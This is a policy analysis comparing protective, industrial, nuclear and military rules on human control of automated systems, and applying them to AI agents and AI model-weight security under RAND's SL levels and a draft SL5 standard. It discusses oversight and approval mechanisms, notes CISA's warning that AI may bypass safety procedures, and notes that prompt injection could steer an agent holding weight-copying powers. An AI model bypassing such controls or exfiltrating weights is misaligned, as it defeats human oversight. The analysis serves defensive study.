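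The study covered only people who attacked or nearly did, so it can't show how many others behaved the same way and never hurt anyone. This limits its use for predicting attacks. Its subjects were mostly individuals with personal motives. A state intelligence service that wants a copy of an AI model, or a military unit planning to cut off a city's electricity, may choose its targets very differently.

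### Whether the Secret Service followed its own system

Before the Butler rally, senior Secret Service officials learned of a threat to Trump, and some of them responded by approving counter-snipers for all of his campaign events. The threat concerned neither that rally nor the man who later fired at him, but GAO concluded that Trump would probably not have had the snipers who stopped the gunman if officials hadn't acted on it. This is about the best evidence in either audit that protection based on assessed threat can work.

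Most of the people who planned security at the site never learned of the threat. The intelligence was highly classified, and the agency normally briefed people within separate chains of command. The head of the Pittsburgh field office said afterwards that he would have asked for more protection if he had known. That may be easier to say in hindsight, but he could hardly have responded to a threat he hadn't been told about.

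The office that coordinated requests for staff and equipment didn't normally ask about risk either. It decided mainly based on what was available. Trump's team asked for better counter-drone equipment, for example, but the agency had already assigned it to the two party conventions. No rule required the agency to divide its resources among the people it protected according to the relative risk to their events.

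Agents also held back requests because of Trump's status. The agent in charge of preparations didn't ask for one specialist unit because she thought a former president wouldn't get it, although GAO found that she could have asked. Of the 41 kinds of asset mentioned in the agency's policies, staff could request 30 for a former president and 29 for a candidate, so the two had very similar options under the policies. But agents had no single list to consult and went by what was customary. Several said they were unlikely to request something they needed if they expected a refusal.

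That last finding should worry anyone who designs approval steps for AI systems. If reviewers often refuse a certain kind of request, staff may stop making it, or may set up their AI agents not to make it. The log would then show few refusals, and the approval process would seem to be working well.

In November 2024, the Secret Service wrote down its process for allocating resources. GAO still found that the new policy didn't make clear how threat information would affect decisions, or give anyone the job of collecting all of it. The Department of Homeland Security agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

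In its 2026 audit, which covers a longer period, GAO counted 83 security incidents over eleven fiscal years, most commonly unlawful entry, suspicious vehicles and disruptions such as interference with a motorcade. The Secret Service updated its protection policies in response to 25 of them. That proportion alone proves little, because officials said that in some of the other cases nobody was harmed, existing measures worked and they found nothing to correct. The greater problem is that staff didn't have to record why they left a policy unchanged, so it is sometimes impossible to tell whether they decided against a change or overlooked the need for one.

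GAO's main example is drones. The Secret Service dealt with drone incidents in 2015, 2016 and 2021 without adopting a policy on civilian drones, and the Butler gunman flew one over the rally site for about 11 minutes before the shooting. GAO argues that written reasons for not acting might have revealed a trend. This may slightly overstate their value, because the three incidents were spread over six years, the first was an accidental contact with a motorcade, and the drones in the third belonged to another government agency. The Secret Service could have written a good reason for doing nothing each time, though a later reviewer could then have questioned those reasons.

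Other policies were out of date. Eight of 22 had gone more than four years without the required review, and one that agents use for trips abroad dates from July 2001. An agreement with the State Department's protective service calls for annual updates but has had none since 1991, and it still lists the Secret Service as part of the Treasury, which the agency left in 2003. Bedayn (2026), in *GAO finds Secret Service left drone threats unaddressed before Trump assassination attempt*, quotes GAO's Nathan Tranquilli, who calls protection a "zero fail mission" and says some of this work "fell to the side" when the Secret Service chose its priorities.

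The proposed rule would need the same kind of upkeep. Somebody would have to notice that an AI system has become a more likely target, tell whoever sets its permissions, and make sure the permissions change. The Secret Service often failed at comparable tasks, even though protection is one of its two main missions and other US forces treat it as a model. A hospital or electricity company that adopted the rule would probably do no better.

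### AI and drones in the Secret Service

The Secret Service's workload is growing. It had handled about 10,000 threat-related cases in 2026 by July, according to ABC News' *'Off the charts'* (2026). Mihalek (2026) also describes a surge in *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*. In October, threats against the agency's full-time protectees were up by more than 40 per cent since the previous year, Graham (2026) reports in *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says*. Chris Kraft, the agency's chief AI officer, told Graham that AI could help staff investigate and monitor threats and find connections between seemingly unrelated information.

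The Secret Service already uses AI for licence plates, facial recognition and other threat analysis, and in March it was recruiting a ten-person group to develop these uses, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. In Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency* (2026), Kraft says the benefit is that AI highlights what people should look at in a mass of data. The software would mostly direct attention, and people would decide what to do. It would still have some influence on events, because agents are unlikely to investigate a threat that it has ranked near the bottom.

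Nextgov/FCW also reports that Kraft supports careful adoption of AI "with a human in the loop", in the reporter's words, but the article doesn't specify which actions would need approval. GAO is more precise about who does what when the agency prepares for a visit. An agent at the site identifies weak points and decides what is needed, the agent leading the preparations justifies the resources, and an office at headquarters reviews the request. GAO's account gives no rule for how much of this work an AI system could do alone.

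Published protective doctrine therefore does not appear to address AI autonomy, and it has no rule that an AI system should do less when the person it helps to protect is a more likely target. The Secret Service may have such a rule in its confidential policies, but nobody can cite it as support.

By law, agency staff need training before they detect, track or take control of drones, and agency policy limits these actions to authorised people. At Butler the counter-drone equipment wasn't working when the gunman flew his drone, and the agent operating it, who lacked the proper training, took hours to fix it. Officials told GAO that equipment used only to detect drones needed no such policy, and compared using it to "turning on a flashlight", but GAO disagreed. A human was in charge of the equipment at Butler, as the proposed rule would require, but he didn't get it working in time.

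The 2021 incident is a better argument for human judgement. Secret Service staff saw several drones at the presidential inauguration and didn't immediately realise they were authorised government aircraft. A system that automatically brought down unidentified drones might have attacked them. But a person can assess only so many drones at once. In October 2026 the agency's deputy director, Matthew Quinn, called drone swarms a problem it hadn't yet solved, according to CBS News' *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"* (2026). Automated air defence involves the same conflict between speed and judgement.

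### From bodyguards to software

Protective services' doctrine doesn't cover AI autonomy, so any argument from bodyguards to software is an analogy. The simplest version is that because presidents get more protection than other people, AI systems that guard presidents should be under more human control.

When a threat rises, protective services add officers and equipment, which is different from restricting what each officer may do. Neither GAO's audits nor the Sussex judgments describe a service that gives officers less freedom to act because the person they guard is a likelier target. If anything, adding protection in response to threats could support giving a president's guards more AI tools, including some that run without supervision. The counter-drone rules do restrict officers, but they apply no matter whom the officers are protecting. Those rules follow from the power to interfere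 with an aircraft, so they are closer to rules based on stakes.

The analogy also depends on timing. Agents prepare for a visit in advance and send requests to headquarters, but a bodyguard who sees a gun has to act at once. So even the guards of the most attractive human targets have wide freedom to act in an emergency. This suggests that an AI system serving a head of state should need an officer's approval for a motorcade route, which can usually wait, but should be able to raise an alarm by itself. The power-grid case is harder because the urgent action, disconnecting a line, can also do damage.

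Bodyguards also earn trust in ways that an AI system can't easily copy. Secret Service agents must spend three years in a field office before taking a permanent protective post, according to GAO. Even so, some bodyguards have killed the people they were protecting, so a guard can be a route for an attack. This part of the analogy does support limiting what any one guard, human or software, can do alone. The case for limits may be stronger for software, because many organisations can run copies of the same model, and a deception that works on one copy may well work on the others.

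The Secret Service's approach to protecting visiting heads of state may be the most useful model. Their office guarantees them some protection, and the threat level helps determine how much. An organisation could likewise require human approval before an AI system shares a president's future movements or copies model weights, then add further controls after learning of a specific threat. If the warning didn't reach the people who needed it, as happened before the Butler shooting, the approval requirement would still apply.

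## Rules for power grids, nuclear sites and air defence

Protective services have had little need for rules about what machines may do alone, because bodyguards do most of their work by hand. Power companies, nuclear operators and armed forces have used automatic equipment for decades, and they expect enemies to attack some of it. Their rules differ on how the threat of attack should affect human control. The main standard for industrial equipment adds a requirement for human approval when the expected attacker is very determined. Nuclear forces require human decisions however likely an attack is. US policy on air defence makes it easier to field weapons that fire on their own when those weapons are meant to stop fast or heavy attacks.

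### Attacker motivation in industrial control

Operational technology is the computer equipment that runs physical machinery, such as valves, turbines and circuit breakers. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing it, grades defences by the kind of attacker they should withstand. RAND grades defences for model weights in the same way, but on a separate scale.

| IEC 62443 level | What the defences should withstand | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
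|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to industrial control | High |

An operator divides its site into zones, assesses the risk to each and gives each a target level. The controls of a large generator might need level 4, while the heating in the canteen needs only level 1. The consequences of an attack therefore affect which level the operator chooses, but the levels are defined by the attacker's motivation, skill and resources. These three rise together, so no level describes an attacker who is highly motivated but has little skill.

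Higher levels mostly add technical requirements, such as stronger checks on who is logging in. But IEC 62443-3-3, the 2013 part of the series that covers whole control systems, also has a requirement for human approval that applies only at level 4. The system must support dual authorization, which the standard calls dual approval, for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process, such as changing a critical process's set point (the temperature or pressure the controls are meant to maintain).

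This is closer to the proposed rule than anything in the EU AI Act, because a more motivated attacker leads to an extra human decision. The exception is that operators shouldn't use dual approval when someone has to act immediately to protect people or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown. More generally, security measures must not interfere with essential functions, so an account that an operator needs for one must not lock, even briefly.

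The standard is only modest evidence for the rule. It reflects agreement among engineers rather than a measured fall in successful attacks, and the engineers wrote it before anyone connected AI agents to industrial equipment. They were adding a second person to check the first. Checking software is a different job, especially if the software works faster or uses more data than a person can follow.

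### Assuming that the attacker gets in

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear energy and grid security, has developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will eventually get into the computers. An organisation that uses the method goes through four steps:

1. Managers and engineers pick the few events that would stop the organisation from doing its most important work.
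2. They map the equipment, people and suppliers on which each event depends.
3. They consider from an attacker's point of view what access and information it would take to cause the event.
4. They change the engineering so that the event can't happen, or does much less harm, even if the attacker controls the computers.

In terms of the standard risk formula, this approach treats threat and vulnerability as close to certain for the worst events and ranks those events by consequence. It avoids the unreliable threat estimates that critics of the formula complain about. It also gives attractiveness little weight, since a plant with no known enemies would get the same protection as one that a hostile state has been studying for years.

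The protections are often fixed restrictions. For example, a boiler's mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and no remote command can keep it shut. An AI system could run such a boiler with considerable freedom, because neither its mistakes nor an attacker's commands would make the boiler burst.

Congress explored the same idea in the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of a defence bill. The Act set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteer energy companies to study ways of isolating the most critical systems, including the use of analogue and non-digital controls. The bill's sponsors pointed to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, where staff could still operate equipment by hand. The Act paid for research but didn't oblige any company to give up digital controls. It suggests that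 lawmakers took manual control seriously, but it doesn't prove that manual control works better.

Manual control of a grid requires somebody to drive to the substation and know what to do there. That is acceptable for restoring power but too slow to stop a fault from spreading. Protective relays, which detect a fault and trip a circuit breaker, typically act within about a tenth of a second. Many older relays are electromechanical and contain no software. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for automatic equipment, but a much weaker one for AI. An operator can leave the fastest actions to relays with fixed settings and require human approval before an AI system changes those settings.

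### AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, and agencies from six other countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, issued joint guidance on this kind of system, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Among other risks, the agencies warn that models of an industrial process may become less accurate over time and that AI may bypass safety procedures.

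The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety. They advise against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions in these plants, and they want operators to have a way to keep working safely if the AI fails. An AI system may still give advice. On a grid, for example, it could predict that a transformer will fail and recommend taking it out of service, but an engineer would decide whether to do so.

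The agencies base this division mainly on AI's unreliability and the physical harm it could do, so the division would apply equally to a water company that nobody wants to attack. It is consistent with the proposed rule's conclusion about the power grid but doesn't support the rule's reason for that conclusion.

### The attacker a nuclear site must defeat

Nuclear regulators set a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public version for power reactors includes trained attackers who are willing to die, several teams acting together, an insider who helps them, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps details such as the number of attackers and their weapons secret. It also tests each site's guards with mock assaults at least once every three years.

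A design basis threat resembles the top levels of IEC 62443, since both derive the required defences from a description of the attacker. But the commission applies the same general description to a reactor near a big city and one in the countryside, without scoring how attractive each is as a target. This is cruder than the proposed rule but easier to enforce, because operators can't get weaker requirements by arguing that their sites are unlikely targets.

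The description also limits what operators have to do. Under the commission's rules, a US power company doesn't have to defend its reactor against an enemy state, because the armed forces are responsible for that. An AI laboratory would have trouble adopting the same limit, since foreign states are among those most likely to steal model weights.

Someone still has to decide which attacker a site must be able to defend against, and that decision affects costs. The GAO reported in 2006 that the commission's staff had proposed including certain weapons in the design basis threat, and that the commission left some of them out after the industry objected. In the GAO's view, this made it look as though the commission had considered what companies could reasonably defend against rather than what terrorists might bring. An AI company that assessed how attractive a target it was, and had to slow down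 its agents if the score was high, would be similarly tempted to understate the threat, and would have no regulator to stop it.

### Two people and a nuclear weapon

The US two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or to certain equipment and codes that control one. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. This is stricter than dual authorization, which requires two approvals but would let the second person approve an AI agent's request without understanding it.

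The rule covers all US nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone is known to be after them. It works together with fixed restrictions, such as locks that stop people from arming a weapon without a code. The rule doesn't apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so it guards against unauthorised use but not against a bad decision by the president.

Checks by several people can also fail because none of them looks properly. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Different crews had skipped or mishandled checks that would have revealed the mistake, probably in part because each expected the others to have done theirs. No attacker was involved, but one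 could have exploited the same habits.

Nuclear powers have also made promises about AI. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

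No outsider can check these promises, because governments don't let rivals inspect their command systems. The promises also allow AI in early warning, as long as a person stays involved. That person would then depend on the software's output to know what was happening. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five US missiles was false, but a single success can't show how often other officers would have done the same.

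Speed matters here too, since a leader might have only minutes to respond to a warning. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an attack had killed its leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history of the programme, the version it built, Perimeter, left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Its designers kept this human step despite extreme time pressure and a very strong fear of attack. Delay might weaken deterrence, but launching by mistake could start a nuclear war.

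### The exemption for air defence

The rules for air defence take the opposite approach. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs US weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve such a weapon before anyone may develop it, and a similar group must approve it again before troops get it.

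Some weapons don't need this senior review. One exemption covers autonomous systems for intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very fast or in such numbers that they could overwhelm the defenders. The exemption has several conditions:

- An operator must supervise the system.
- Its targets must be materiel, such as missiles or drones, and not people.
- It must be for local defence.
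- It must protect an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

A weapon that qualifies still needs ordinary approval, realistic tests and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why the weapon is used, rather than manual control of each shot. A ship's captain might switch on an automatic gun when missiles are likely, watch what it does and switch it off afterwards.

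So the expectation of heavy attack makes autonomy easier to approve. The proposed rule is mainly about attackers who want to take over or deceive the system, so this isn't quite its reverse. A missile crew attacking a ship wants to get past its guns, and a slow human decision would help the missile. To guard against an enemy who wants to turn the guns on a friendly aircraft, the Department of Defense requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the consequences of interference. It also requires a new senior review of any weapon that originally needed one if the countermeasures expected from an enemy change substantially.

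The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent that guards a laboratory's servers or advises a grid operator. The exemption is a precedent for such agents only by analogy.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public, though the department may have changed the text without publishing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must by law notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days.

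The memorandum is meant to speed up the use of AI, though it also requires systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried update could endanger US troops and allies, particularly if it cut testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgement.

Others want the directive to cover more. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which chooses targets and directs drones should count as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs far from any munitions. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't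 Need an Overhaul* warns that people often confuse operator-supervised weapons with other kinds. This matters for the air-defence exemption because supervision is one of its main conditions.

### What happened on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and had automatic modes, but the captain decided to fire.

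Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing on a normal route, but members of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. They had also wrongly linked it to an identification signal used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to shoot.

The US Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to unconsciously distort correct data. They also concluded that the captain had acted prudently given what his crew had told him and how little time he had. The large screens didn't help, since they didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

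A human in the loop therefore failed to prevent the disaster and partly caused it. An automatic system might also have shot down the airliner. Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude but did not identify it as a civilian flight, and a simple rule about aircraft approaching from Iran might have led to the same result.

The crew also had a recent reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun for this kind of attack, but the crew had left it on standby rather than in the mode in which it would have fired by itself. The two cases give little support to any single level of control, because one crew used force too readily and the other didn't activate a defence that might have saved lives.

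### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed one of them, a British Tornado, and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired.

British investigators found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and the battery was cut off from the wider network that might have corrected the mistake. The operators had the authority to refuse to fire but hardly any way to tell that they should, and their training had concentrated on reacting quickly to threats, with little on how to spot a false alarm.

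On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written a history of autonomous weapons, the crew saw what looked like an incoming missile and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The officer meant only to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

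The first crew had to approve each shot, while the second supervised a system that could fire unless they stopped it. Neither arrangement worked. Both crews relied on the same software to tell them what was in the sky. If an operator's only evidence is the machine's own classification, requiring their approval adds very little.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance afterwards. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system was working mostly around friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement, with better software, displays and training to support it.

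These shootings happened long before the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012, so they can't show whether the directive works. But they reveal a gap in its reasoning. The exemption depends on what a weapon is *intended* for. Patriot was certainly intended for fast and heavy attacks, but that doesn't mean such an attack is under way on a particular day. Commanders also need to know when to switch off the automatic mode, and they need a way to tell when the sky is full of their own aircraft.

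### The argument about machine speed

People have revived the case for autonomy in 2026 because AI can speed up many kinds of attack. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that a human review step can guarantee defeat if an enemy acts in minutes. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A company that takes a week to approve each repair could therefore be attacked before it fixes the flaw.

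The essay also questions how much human review achieves. If reviewers repeat all the AI's work, there is little point in using the AI, and if they don't, they can catch only obvious errors. The essay cites reports that Israeli officers approved target lists from an AI system called Lavender too quickly to check them properly. It also gives an example without AI. Microsoft hired American "digital escorts" to enter changes to US government systems on behalf of engineers in China, but the escorts often didn't understand the changes. In both cases, according to the essay, a human approved the work without really controlling it, so the review caused delay but added little safety.

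This is a serious objection to the proposed rule, but it doesn't justify removing people everywhere. The essay acknowledges that an organisation can also slow the system down or narrow its job until a person can check it. It also treats an automatic repair to an isolated computer very differently from a lethal strike.

CSIS adds that human operators can't process the amount of data that large numbers of drones will produce. Most drones today also need a constant radio link to a person. An enemy can attack human control by jamming that link, which leaves a drone useless if it can do nothing without its operator. The paper is less convincing on how far others have gone towards autonomy, because it says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

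Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth takes the argument furthest. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes him as believing that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The article also describes a GAO survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Keeping a person on the loop requires that monitoring. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

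In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that ground war calls for judgement that AI doesn't have. As a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire at what radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all indicated was the enemy, and they hit two Rangers. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

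His story is odd evidence for that conclusion, since the human decision went wrong. It better supports using AI as an adviser than relying on people as a safeguard. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. Air defence mostly operates in those places, although the Patriot cases show that even the sky can be confusing. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 made a related complaint, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

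Burak Oktenli proposes a compromise in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He thinks slowing every system to human speed would be a mistake, but he objects that a supervisor has no real authority over an action that finishes before anyone can stop it. He would add a separate mechanism, outside the AI model, to check whether each action has permission. Deceiving the model would then not get an attacker past the check. Low-stakes, reversible actions could go ahead without a person's approval. Before a strike that might do irreversible harm, the system would have to wait for approval, and cancel the strike if no answer came in time.

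Putting the check outside the model makes sense for any AI agent, because it turns part of human control into a fixed restriction. Giving up by default is harder to apply to defence. If an autonomous drone doesn't attack, someone can usually try again later, but if a ship's gun doesn't fire at an incoming missile, the crew may die.

Software that responds quickly can still respond wrongly. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, report that agents trained by trial and error are good at quick choices, such as which part of a network to isolate, but struggle with networks unlike those they trained on. An intelligent attacker therefore has good reason to create unfamiliar conditions. Any rule that grants more autonomy during a heavy attack has a similar weakness, since the attacker decides when the attack is heavy. A defender who adopts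 such a rule should limit the automatic mode to a few kinds of action.

### Time, reversibility and human ability

The different rules make more sense when one compares the tasks they govern.

| Task | Time to decide | Can people undo it? | Can a person do it? | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a set point in a critical process | Usually minutes or longer | Often, if nothing has broken | Yes | Dual approval at IEC 62443's highest level |
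| Disconnect a faulty power line | About a tenth of a second | Usually | No | Automatic relay with fixed settings |
| Use a nuclear weapon | Minutes to days | No | Yes | Human decision |
| Stop a wave of incoming missiles | Seconds to minutes | No | Often not | Autonomous system with a supervisor |

Time is the easiest condition to check. If a person can't respond before the harm happens, requiring approval has the same effect as forbidding the action. Sometimes that is the right choice, but whoever writes the rule should make it openly. The time pressure also has to come from the task itself. If a motorcade route needs approval in 30 seconds because a planner left it until the last moment, the planner should start earlier.

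Reversibility is more complicated, because failing to act can also be irreversible. Nuclear use and missile defence both involve weapons that nobody can call back. Their rules differ largely because a state that holds back from a nuclear launch can usually still launch later, while a ship that doesn't fire at an incoming missile may not get another chance. At an AI laboratory, copying the weights to an outside server is permanent, while blocking a genuine request delays it by a few hours. An agent could therefore be allowed to block transfers by itself but need two people to approve one.

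Disconnecting a power line can prevent a blackout or start one, so an AI system that guards a grid shouldn't have general permission to disconnect equipment whenever it suspects an attack. Engineers could let it isolate a few circuits they know the grid can spare, and leave larger disconnections to operators or relays.

To do the task at all, a person needs information as well as time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, which was long enough to fire or refuse to, but they had no independent way to identify their target. An officer who approves a president's route can look at a map, call the police and ask why the software's route uses one bridge rather than another. If the officer sees only a green light from the same system that proposed the route, having a human in the loop adds hardly any protection.

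## Security standards for AI model weights

No regulator gives AI laboratories anything like the design basis threat that US reactors must defend against, so security researchers have tried to supply one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five kinds of attacker and the defences each would require. Later documents build on this scale and set detailed limits on the people who handle weights, but they contain much less about what an AI agent may do by itself.

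### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each one was for attackers at five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). They then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level (SL1 to SL5) whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

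| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds for people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access only for relevant groups of staff, a log of who used the weights, basic training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Hardware security keys, a record of every sensitive action, regular training and drills |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Caps on the number of people with access, background checks, approval by two people for changes to sensitive code |
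| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Further checks before even two people together can reach the machines, a screening programme like the one for US nuclear-weapons staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Nobody works with the system alone, several people approve anything that leaves it, bodyguards for key staff |

The main difference between the two highest categories of attacker is the priority a state gives the operation. A leading agency can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but a state can carry out only a handful of OC5 operations. The same intelligence service could therefore belong in either category, depending on how much its government wants the weights. This makes the scale close to a measure of adversary incentive, so a laboratory whose model becomes more valuable may need a higher security level even if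 its adversaries have not become more skilled.

RAND lets each laboratory decide which attackers to prepare for, and the levels show what defences that choice implies. RAND says a system at any level from SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but that a system at SL5 could only plausibly stop most of its attackers. In 2024 nobody could reach SL5, and RAND thought that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

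The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The national security experts said most of the state operations they knew about had never become public, so public records can't resolve the disagreement. The top levels are therefore informed compromises, and nobody has measured how well they work.

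### Caps, screening and second approvals

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them and introduces dual authorization. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy of the full weights. Like the industrial standard IEC 62443, RAND adds a human decision to counter a more dangerous kind of attacker, but it does so in the middle of its scale rather than at the top.

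SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. Anyone with access to the weights goes through extensive screening every six months. Some of the experts wanted far fewer people, perhaps a few dozen at most, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces make this choice easier, because researchers who can run experiments but can't copy the model pose much less risk.

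Staff also learn to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US defence study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. Staff have far less experience of recognising a hijacked AI agent.

At SL4 and above, hardware limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In RAND's example, the limit is 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, so a full copy would take 20 years to get out. This fixed limit was among the most disputed measures. Some experts called it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would badly disrupt research.

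The caps limit the number of people with access, so they become less effective when those people delegate work to AI agents. Suppose one of the 20 people allowed to copy weights gives that power to an agent that takes requests from the whole company. The official count would still be 20, but anyone who can instruct the agent, or plant a prompt injection in what it reads, would have some influence over copying. A laboratory that uses agents this way would have to count those people too, or not let agents copy weights at all.

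### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to turn the highest level into requirements that a laboratory could build to. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, though contributing doesn't imply agreement with the whole draft.

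The assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state also gives the attacker infrastructure and access that it has built up over decades.

The draft's main use case is a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that by then a model's value will come increasingly from the research it does inside the company rather than from sales to customers. States will have strong reasons to steal such a model or to stop rivals from having it. This argument rests on adversaries' incentives, but the draft doesn't require anyone to score them. Each laboratory sets capability thresholds to decide which of its models need protection.

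The design puts the most sensitive things behind several boundaries:

1. The whole network has no connection to the outside world. It can extend over several sites, which encrypted lines connect.
2. Within this network, "weight enclaves" hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to them, for example to train or run them. Only software that has passed tests and carries a digital signature can run there. Each enclave stays in one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it.
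3. AI models run their research experiments outside the enclaves but still on the isolated network. These experiments take place in confined areas, which are physical or virtual machines with few privileges.

People face strict limits as well. The draft divides staff into five tiers by what they can access and calls those in the top tier custodians. Each laboratory chooses which actions need dual authorization, with an emphasis on those involving protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian.

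The draft separately requires two-person integrity: two authorised people must be present at all times in the secure rooms that house the network. Anyone who isn't a custodian needs an escort. Being present is a stronger check than giving approval because the second person can see what the first one does, as under the US two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

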